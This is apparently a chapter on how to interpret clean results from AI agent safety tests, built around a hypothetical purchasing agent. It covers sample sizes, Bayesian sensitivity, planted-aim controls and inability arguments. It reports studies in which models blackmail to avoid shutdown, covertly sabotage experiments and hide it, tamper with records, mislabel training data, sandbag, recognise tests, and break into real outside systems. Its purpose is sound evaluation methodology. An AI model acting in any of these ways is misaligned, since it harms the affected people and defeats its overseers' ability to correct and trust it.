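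Prompts that fail only occasionally can be common. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then 150 times. The overall rate of unsafe answers from Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five runs per prompt were enough to measure the average, but they missed half or more of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer. Some of the extra prompts may be false alarms, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers, and 150 answers per prompt give it many chances to flag a safe one.

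After a clean test of 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, the tester should therefore report two bounds. Based on the number of scenarios, up to 5.8% of them could be live, assuming the runs expose any live scenario. Within any one scenario, the agent could be rerouting in up to 14% of runs.

Decisions within a single run can also depend on one another. If an agent has a 1% chance of paying late at each of 100 points in a run, and each decision is independent, it will pay late at least once in about 63% of runs. If it decides once at the start, it will pay late in 1% of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an internal research model that broke into an outside company's system during a security exercise and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Researchers restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up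 to ten actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model's later decisions were fairly independent, in which case it would probably have stopped eventually, or strongly correlated, in which case it might have carried on indefinitely.

Restarting the purchasing agent from the moment it meets the minimum order would save the tester months of simulated orders. But all the restarted runs share one history, so they are useful for studying that moment and much less useful for finding out what the agent does elsewhere.

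### Forecasting from the riskiest scenarios

Some researchers have tried to predict behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test at all. The starting point for Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is that a query which has just produced a safe answer still has some chance of producing an unsafe one. They call that chance its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

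1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The few queries with the largest probabilities often account for much of the risk, so the researchers forecast how the largest probability grows as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and fit a straight line through them.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In natural logarithms, −log p is 6.9 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so it falls by a third as the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third with every further tenfold increase. It would be 3.1 at 10,000 queries, a probability of 4.6%, and 2.0 at 100,000 queries, a probability of about 13%. A tester whose worst query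 in 1,000 had a 1% chance of going wrong should therefore expect the worst in 100,000 to have about a 13% chance.

Jones and colleagues mostly tested their forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

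They also used 100,000 sets of instructions to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points on questions where no instructions in the smaller test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a possible future problem, but not to certify that an agent is safe.

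The method is much harder to apply to long agent runs. In most of the experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. An agent can pay late through many sequences of actions, so the tester has to estimate the probability by repeating the run. To do this for ordinary answers, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. That many agent runs at $10 each would cost at least $10 million. With only 20 runs per scenario, the estimate for most scenarios with a 2% chance of harm will be zero, and the tester may be unable to fit a line.

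A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to its actions, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. In the mailbox study's conflict over model weights, a forecast based on the model's multiple-choice answers would have missed the harm the model did in its tool calls. The forecasts depend on real queries resembling those in the test, and the researchers checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. If the manufacturer gives the agent a new payment tool next year, the agent will face situations unlike any in the test.

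### Two cases of limited coverage

In one of Anthropic's older tests, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. However, when Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5, it didn't trust the results from the suite that includes this test to represent real situations. The system card, Anthropic's report on testing that model, describes the suite as "many similar variants of three core scenarios", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, and adds that the model often remarked that it was being tested. If the true number of scenarios is three, even a perfect record leaves an upper bound of 63% on the share of scenarios in which the model would misbehave.

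A model that recognises a test can recognise it in every repeat, so extra runs don't help. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Sonnet 4.5 had reached its near-zero rate after training on similar artificial scenarios. Anthropic found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

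Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They found models secretly sabotaging research, helping to hide fraud, mislabelling other models' behaviour, and coaching an employee to leak confidential information. These included Claude models with perfect blackmail scores. Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with a company's records to protect its founder in 8 of 20 runs. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when told that the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse such requests. When the instructions reversed which label would be penalised, the figure fell to 16.7%.

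Two of the new scenarios involved behavior much like rerouting. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment and lost its permission to post about it. It then planted a file that disabled the experiment while the run appeared to succeed. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models tested never did so in 200 runs combined. Those 200 runs put their average rate below about 1.5%, but each model had only 20 runs, so the rate for any one of them could still be as high as 14%.

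In the other scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety claim. The system blocked its email to outside auditors, so it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a channel that other companies could read. Opus 4.5 scored zero when the researchers counted leaks over 20 fresh runs, but they counted only information that the model sent out itself, because they had no reliable automatic way to detect coaching. They had also revised the scenario, and earlier versions with a more active human go-between had produced more leaks. If the scoring rule for the purchasing agent covers late payments but not damaging ratings, an agent that switches to damaging ratings will score zero however many times it is run.

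Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so their rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in real use. They also warn that a low rate for one model may only mean they hadn't found the version of the scenario that makes it fail.

A search through records can have the same kind of gap. During some of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, a configuration mistake left Claude models connected to the real internet, and they broke into outside systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, from runs that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts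 and found no other incidents as serious. The large size of the first scan could not make up for the missing transcripts, because statistical bounds apply only to the records searched.

Anthropic's tests before release also had a gap, because they had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted limits. After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs of the right scenario would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.18²). The automated tester was trying to provoke harm, so a fixed scenario would probably give a lower rate, but even at 30%, nine runs would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

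### Dividing a fixed budget

The tester should use the harmless tasks to settle how long a run needs to be before deciding how many runs to do. A run that ends before the agent can pay late cannot show the behaviour. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls with a limit of 10,000 tokens and in 74.4% with a limit of 32,000. The lower limit had cut off some calls before the model reached its answer. Extra calls at that limit would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

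Several short runs are sometimes better value than one long run. In the earlier example, a $1 run succeeded 20% of the time and a $10 run 60% of the time. If every short run has the same 20% chance, ten of them will succeed at least once 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. But the agent might instead always succeed in a fifth of the scenarios and always run out of tokens in the rest. Ten short runs of one scenario would then still have only a 20% chance of at least one success, since repeating a run doesn't give the agent a skill it lacks. The tester can distinguish the two cases by running several harmless scenarios a few times each.

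The tester must still choose between more runs and more scenarios. If extra scenarios took no work to create, the tester should run each one once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for estimates based on a fixed total of responses, provided that adding independent prompts takes no extra work. But someone has to write each rerouting scenario, check that late payment would ruin the firm, and build a matched harmless task.

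Suppose each scenario costs $200 to prepare, each run costs $10, and the tester has $20,000. If 5% of scenarios are live, the formula for missing the behaviour gives these results.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Chance of missing it if live scenarios show it in 20% of runs | Chance if they show it in 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 38% | 91% |
| 10 | 66 | 5% | 55% |
| 20 | 50 | 8% | 43% |
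| 50 | 28 | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | 16 | 44% | 49% |

Ten runs per scenario work best if live scenarios show the behaviour often, and 50 if they show it rarely. A tester who doesn't know which to expect could reasonably choose 20, which does fairly well in both columns. If scenarios become easier to write, the tester should add more that differ in ways that might matter to the agent, such as what it would gain from the firm's ruin, and not just in the firm's name.

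The tester can also hold back part of the budget and use it where the first runs look most worrying. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that dividing the same budget better between tasks and repeats narrowed confidence intervals on a coding benchmark by a median of 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank prompts that had not failed in five attempts by how likely they were to fail later. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, whereas a random tenth would have contained about 10%. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen.

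If the purchasing agent has never ruined a firm, the tester has no failures to compare but can look for near misses. The agent may have opened the payment schedule without changing it, or mentioned in its reasoning that the firm was short of cash. With $20,000, the tester might run 40 scenarios 20 times each for $16,000, then spend the other $4,000 on 50 more runs of each of the eight most suspicious. If scenarios that can produce the behaviour do so in 20% of runs, the first round's chance of missing it is 13%, up from 8% if the whole budget went to that round, but the tester gets much more evidence about the scenarios most likely to produce it.

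Every scenario needs some runs before the tester concentrates on a few. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) examines a method that chooses each prompt based on the results so far. On one safety benchmark, after as many runs as there were prompts, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts, so its estimates for the rest came entirely from prior assumptions. The final report also needs to treat the extra runs separately. They tighten the bound for the eight scenarios that received them, but the number of scenarios tried is still 40, so up to 7.2% of scenarios could be live even if the tests would have revealed every live one.

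## What a null result supports

Suppose the purchasing agent leaves the small firm alone in all 100 runs of the harm test, each in a different scenario. The tester can be 95% confident that it would reroute in fewer than about 3% of such runs. But the manufacturer wants to know whether the agent was trying to ruin the firm, and an agent that had that goal but never thought of paying late would have produced the same results.

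### Three different claims

A tester with a clean record may be tempted to claim any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the manufacturer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: the agent rarely reroutes in this set-up | Enough clean runs, in scenarios like those it will meet at work | It is unlikely to reroute as long as nothing changes |
| Inability: it can't find or carry out another route | Failure on matched harmless tasks, after serious attempts to raise its performance | It can't cause the harm another way until its skill or tools improve |
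| No aim: it doesn't want the firm ruined | Clean runs by an agent that could have rerouted and had no other reason to hold back | The harm was incidental |

Only the claim that the agent does not aim at the harm supports calling the harm incidental. An agent that strongly wants the firm gone may still reroute rarely because it is clumsy, or never because it is incapable.

Evidence that an agent couldn't do a harm also weakens the case that it doesn't aim to. If the tester knows the agent couldn't have done the harm, the agent's clean record is no evidence about what it wants. A developer can argue that an agent is safe because it can't do the harm, or because it had the chance and didn't take it, but the same runs can't support both arguments.

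### Bayes' rule and the purchasing agent

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence. Write W for the agent wanting the ruin and N for the clean record. Then

P(W | N) = P(W) × P(N | W) / (P(W) × P(N | W) + P(not W) × P(N | not W)).

P(W) is the prior, the tester's estimate before the runs of the probability that the agent wants the harm. P(N | W) is the chance of a clean record if it does. We'll take the prior to be 20% and assume for now that an agent that doesn't want the harm never reroutes, so P(N | not W) = 1.

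A test reveals that an agent wants to pursue a harm only if the agent notices that its route is blocked, plans another route and carries out the plan, and the tester then records the result. The sensitivity of one run is the product of the success rates of these steps, each measured among the runs that got past the previous step. If the sensitivity is s, the chance that such an agent goes undetected in 100 runs is (1 − s)¹⁰⁰.

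| | Abler agent | Less able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the block | .5 | .2 |
| Plans another route | .2 | .1 |
| Carries out the plan | .6 | .3 |
| Tester records it | .9 | .9 |
| Sensitivity per run | 5.4% | 0.54% |
| Chance of 100 clean runs if it wants the ruin | 0.4% | 58% |
| Probability that it wants the ruin, after 100 clean runs | 0.1% | 13% |

The abler agent's clean record lowers the probability that it wants to cause the harm from 20% to about 0.1%: 0.2 × 0.0039 / (0.2 × 0.0039 + 0.8) ≈ 0.001. The same record lowers the probability for the less able agent only from 20% to 13%. That agent would need about 1,025 clean runs to provide as much evidence as 100 from the abler one.

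The prior is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 0.4% for the more capable agent and 37% for the less capable one, so the disagreement matters much less when the test is sensitive.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how low the probability must be by comparing how bad it would be to clear a dangerous model with how bad it would be to delay a safe one. If wrongly clearing the purchasing agent would be 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the manufacturer should clear it only when the odds that it wants to pursue the harm are at most 1 to 20. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so the clean record has to cut the odds by a factor of five. That takes 29 runs of the more capable agent or 298 of the less capable one.

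In practice the tester won't know the sensitivity exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5.4% or 0.54%. If the agent has the want, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.4% at the higher sensitivity and 58% at the lower. The correct method is to average these two chances, which leaves about a 7% chance that the agent has the want. Averaging the sensitivities to 3% instead would leave about 1%. That is too low because it doesn't account for how much more likely a clean record is if the test is insensitive.

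The assumption that an agent without the want never reroutes may also be wrong. An agent that only wants to save money will sometimes pay late too. If it did so in 5% of runs, and an agent that wanted the ruin did so in 5.4%, then 100 clean runs would reduce the probability of a want only to 14%. Kaur notes that any test's value depends on the gap between these two rates. In one example, a test catches 90% of harmful models but also flags 85% of acceptable ones. Five clean results from it are weaker evidence than one from a test with rates of 90% and 10%. Someone testing the purchasing agent can widen the gap by scoring only acts that save no money, such as a damaging rating.

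The sensitivity must also be calculated for the same runs that are counted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits of whether a language model will weaken controls on itself, with 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios. Before calculating a rate, the evaluators drop any audit in which the model never reached the decision point. This rule is sensible for measuring propensity, but it changes both the sensitivity and the number of runs. If the tester drops the half of the runs in which the abler agent would have missed the block, the sensitivity of each remaining run doubles to 10.8%, but only 50 runs remain, and the probability that the agent wants to do the harm is still about 0.1%. Using 10.8% with all 100 runs would wrongly reduce that probability to about three in a million.

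### Why repeats stop helping

All of this treats each run as a fresh chance for the agent to succeed. That is reasonable if the agent thinks of late payment on some days and not on others, but it may be an agent that never would. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent can't do the task at all, however often it tries, and otherwise it has the abler agent's 5.4% sensitivity. The chance of n clean runs from an agent with the want is then

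P(N | W) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.054)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays at 0.5. The probability of a want can therefore never fall below

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%.

It is already 11% after 100 runs and would still be 11% after a million. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the manufacturer needed it below 5%, so no number of clean runs could clear this agent.

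More generally, let π be the prior probability that the agent wants to pursue the harm, and let u be the chance that an agent with that desire would be unable to act on it in any run. The floor is then πu / (πu + 1 − π). With a prior of 20%, the floor depends on u as follows.

| Chance of lasting inability | Lowest possible probability of a want |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
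| 1% | 0.2% |

A few dozen successful runs of harmless tasks can lower the chance that the agent has a lasting inability to do the harm, which even a million null results on the harm test can't do. If the agent succeeds at a few harmless tasks that closely match the harmful one, that chance might drop from 50% to 5%. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the match is worse than it looks.

The harm test is almost useless for estimating ability. If an agent's ability to do the harm is unrelated to whether it wants to, 100 clean runs raise the chance that it is unable from 50% to only about 56%, because most able agents would also have left the firm alone. Kaur similarly concludes that in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs, a clean record barely distinguishes a model that could produce the harm from one that couldn't, however many attempts fail.

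Anything else that holds the agent back in every run creates the same kind of floor. If there is a 30% chance that an agent that wants to cause the harm would recognise every run as a test and behave, the probability that the agent wants to cause the harm can't fall below 7%, even if it is certainly able to.

### Absence of evidence

The common scientific slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is false as a general rule, though the evidence from absence can be very weak. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan using the Law of Likelihood. Under this principle, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and favours it more strongly the greater the ratio between the two probabilities. So if seeing something would favour a hypothesis, failing to see it must count against that hypothesis at least a little.

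Sober's main example is the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. Finding one favours the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, while failing to find one counts against it only slightly, because few animals leave fossils and palaeontologists find few of those. Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so wide that small fish escape. A catch without small fish is no evidence about whether the lake contains any, because the net would have caught none either way.

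The less able purchasing agent is like the fossil search, and an agent that can't reroute at all is like the net. For the more able agent, a late payment is much stronger evidence than a clean run. Suppose an agent without the want pays late by accident in one run out of 1,000. A single late payment then multiplies the odds that the agent has the want by 54, while a single clean run reduces them by about 5%, so it takes about 73 clean runs to cancel one late payment.

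In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that this kind of account doesn't fit how geologists work. They treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer suggests that they are justified because the gap gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason for a tester to follow up a weak null result, for instance by finding out whether the agent ever opened the payment schedule, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to want the ruin. Comparing likelihoods also requires only that finding the evidence be more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, not that it be highly probable.

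### Measuring sensitivity with a planted aim

The calculation used invented success rates. To measure real ones, a tester needs an agent that definitely aims to cause the ruin. The practical way to get one is to give that aim to a copy of the original agent, either by writing it into the copy's instructions or by training the copy until it acts on it. The copy then takes the harm test with the same tools and budget as the original.

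Suppose that in 500 runs the copy notices the block 250 times, plans another route in 50 of those runs and carries it out in 30, and the tester's scoring detects 27 of these. The rates for the four steps are .5, .2, .6 and .9, and the overall rate is 27 in 500, or 5.4%. With only 500 runs, the true overall rate could easily be from 3.7% to 7.7%. Even if it is 3.7%, the probability that the original agent wants to cause the harm would fall to 0.6% after 100 clean runs.

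The tester knows that the copy has the aim, so they can read its runs closely and find the three cases that the scoring missed. Without a planted aim, the scoring is hard to check. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage by four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who reviewed some of them found only false alarms. The researchers write that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. Reviewing flagged runs also can't reveal sabotage that the grader fails to flag. A copy instructed to sabotage the research could have supplied both confirmed sabotage for tuning and examples of what the grader missed.

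Kaur considers this kind of control essential and writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

If an instructed copy refuses an order to ruin a supplier, the test can look less sensitive than it is. Using a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained not to refuse, reduces this problem. Overestimating the test's sensitivity is more dangerous, because it makes a null result look stronger than it is. A planted aim may be easier to detect than one the agent acquired by itself. An aim in the instructions stays in front of the agent throughout the run, so the agent is less likely to lose track of it. The instructions also state that ruin is the goal, which may be half of the idea the agent needs. An aim picked up in training might be weaker, arise only in certain situations, or come with a habit of concealment.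 Kaur warns that if the real agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high.

Even planted behaviours vary greatly in how easy they are to detect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained some on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Many of these models readily disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what it was hiding.

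With its best tool, the investigator succeeded 58% of the time overall, but more than 80% on models trained on documents. Its success also depended on the type of behaviour. Using ordinary conversation, it identified a behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to the aim tested and the way it was planted. The researchers planted the hidden behaviour in every model, so the study can't show whether one that wasn't planted would be harder to find.

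*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises a similar doubt about experiments like the password-locking ones described earlier. Models that came to underperform naturally might do so by a different mechanism. The essay suggests that success with a few very different examples would do much to resolve this doubt. For the purchasing agent, the tester could make one copy by instruction, one by training on conversations and one by training on documents, and give a fourth only a mild preference for seeing the firm fail. The lowest of the four sensitivities is the safest to use.

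If an acquired aim were only a tenth as easy to detect as the planted one, the sensitivity would be 0.54% instead of 5.4%. After 100 clean runs, the chance that the agent has such an aim would then be 13% instead of 0.1%.

### Arguments from inability

A developer can argue that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, which avoids the question of what its goals are. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) make this argument about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They treat stealth and situational awareness as prerequisites for successful scheming. They use five tests for stealth, which is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven for situational awareness, which is a model's ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment, and to use the results. They conclude that a model that doesn't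 succeed on these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. None of the models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

The logic is sound if the harm requires these abilities and the tests measure them. The argument concerns severe harm that a model has to pursue covertly, but the purchasing agent may not need stealth. If nobody at the manufacturer reviews payment dates, the agent can ruin the small firm by openly paying late, so a poor stealth score would be no reason to think the firm is safe.

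The essay from Redwood Research is about whether a low score proves a lack of ability. It treats a capability test as an attempt to set an upper limit on the harm a model could do in a given job. To set that limit, the tester replaces the model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, such as a helpful-only version prompted to do as much harm as it can, and measures what it achieves. If the stand-in is less effective than the real model could be, the limit is too low.

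The essay mostly concerns models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose. A developer can try to show that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging, for example because it can't work out how to, or because its scores follow the usual trend from smaller models to larger ones. Or the developer can fine-tune the model on similar tasks. This works only if a model that would sandbag in the final test also sandbags on the training tasks, and the training then removes that behavior.

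Either condition can fail. A model may sandbag on only one kind of task, as the model described earlier did on hacking exercises, and training on other tasks then can't correct it. Training on human demonstrations can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that imitated the humans might well do worse. An agent trained on a purchasing clerk's records might likewise fail at the tax task, which it could have solved by trying hundreds of payment schedules in a spreadsheet.

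Inability arguments are strongest when the model fails by a wide margin on tasks much easier than the harm, since imperfect elicitation is then less likely to explain the failure. They are weakest when the model nearly succeeds. If the purchasing agent can't work out that a firm without cash may go out of business, even when the tester explains how invoices work, the manufacturer has good reason to think that the agent couldn't have planned the firm's ruin. If the agent chooses the invoices but enters the dates in the wrong format, a small fix could make it capable of the harm.

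### How a null result expires

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported on a simulated company network that the institute had built to be harder to attack than any of its earlier ones. It had strong security controls and, unlike the earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break in on every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sol's successors succeeded in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't reflect what ordinary users can do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for "a lot longer".

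Sol's failures are evidence about Sol, but a conclusion that OpenAI's models couldn't break into a well-defended network would have been wrong once the next model arrived. The test also needed a long time limit. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to get in, so a tester who stopped every run after 36 hours would have recorded a failure at least half the time.

The models were told to break in, so these results concern ability, and claims of inability go out of date most abruptly. Phuong and colleagues' reassuring 2025 conclusion has the same limitation, so it can't rule out the risk in the much stronger models released since.

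An upgrade can be especially risky after a null result that depended on inability. In the example with a 50% chance of lasting inability, 100 clean runs left an 11% chance that the purchasing agent wanted to ruin suppliers, nearly all of it from the possibility that the agent wanted to but couldn't. If the manufacturer moves the agent to a stronger model that has the same aims and no longer lacks the skill, there is an 11% chance that the agent is now both willing and able to ruin suppliers, despite its clean test record. Another 100 clean runs with the stronger model, at a sensitivity of 5.4%, would lower that chance to about 0.05%.

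Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests at intervals, as scaffolds and training methods improve. Each test then sets a limit that holds until the next one. This works only if the developer controls the model and can respond when a test goes badly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can improve the model without telling anyone.

### Verdicts, wording and retests

Once the tester knows whether the agent could have rerouted and whether it did, the possible verdicts are as follows.

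| Ability to reroute | Rerouting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Not seen | The harm was probably incidental. The calculation gives the remaining doubt |
| Shown | Seen | The harm was probably sought, provided that the tester has ruled out accidents and other aims, such as saving money |
| Not shown | Not seen | Undecided. The result supports only the claim that rerouting is rare in this set-up |
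| Not shown | Seen | The agent was able after all, so the harmless task was too hard or a poor match. Judge the rerouting as if ability had been shown |

"Not shown" covers both an agent that failed the harmless task and one that never attempted it. A tester with good evidence that the agent couldn't have rerouted at the time can say so, but the harm remains unclassified.

Souly and colleagues word their null result carefully. They report "no instances" of sabotage and describe this as "initial evidence against" a propensity for it in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They add that a model might sabotage research only when confident of not getting caught, that they tried a limited set of scenarios, and that they didn't test other ways of doing harm. They also report how often this model mentioned that it might be in a test (12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it). Those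 figures help readers assess whether the model's recognition of the test explains the clean record. The report would have been stronger still if it had measured the tests' sensitivity.

A report on the purchasing agent could follow the same pattern. Suppose the agent succeeds at 70% of harmless tasks after the improvements described earlier, and a copy with a planted aim reroutes in 30 of 50 runs.

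After blocking small orders, the testers ran the purchasing agent in 100 different scenarios. It never took another route to the supplier's ruin, and the scoring covered late payments, rejected deliveries and damaging ratings. In similar scenarios, the rate of rerouting is probably below 3%. The agent did find another route in 70% of matched harmless tasks, and a copy instructed to ruin the supplier rerouted in 60% of runs. Before the test, the testers put the probability that the agent wanted the ruin at 20%. They now put it at about 1%, which allows for a 5% chance that an agent with that aim would hold back in every run, for example because it recognised the test. The estimate barely changes if an aim of the agent's own would lead it to reroute only a tenth as often as the instructed copy did. The results support the conclusion that the original harm was incidental, but they apply only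 to the model version and conditions tested, including the prompts, tools and token budget listed in the appendix.

The 1% comes almost entirely from the 5% allowance. With an agent this able, bad luck is very unlikely to explain 100 clean runs, so further runs would add almost nothing. Anyone challenging the verdict would need to dispute the allowance or the prior.

The tester should also list the changes that would make the report out of date:

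- a new or updated model, including an update that the model's developer makes without announcing it;
- further training of any kind, which can change both skill and aims;
- new tools or permissions, a better memory or a larger token budget;
- new instructions or incentives, such as a target for buying second-hand machinery, that would give the agent a reason to want a supplier bankrupt;
- less supervision, if fear of discovery could explain the clean record;
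- suppliers or market conditions unlike those in the scenarios;
- the discovery of a fault in the scoring, the simulation or the collection of the records.

After a change that should affect only skill, such as a larger token budget, the tester can start by rerunning only the harmless tasks. If the agent's success rate hasn't changed, the old result probably still holds. If it has risen from 15% to 70%, the earlier clean runs came from an agent that could seldom have rerouted, and the tester should repeat the harm test before the manufacturer deploys the new version. A new model or further training may also change the agent's aims, so the tester should then repeat the harm test whatever the harmless tasks show.
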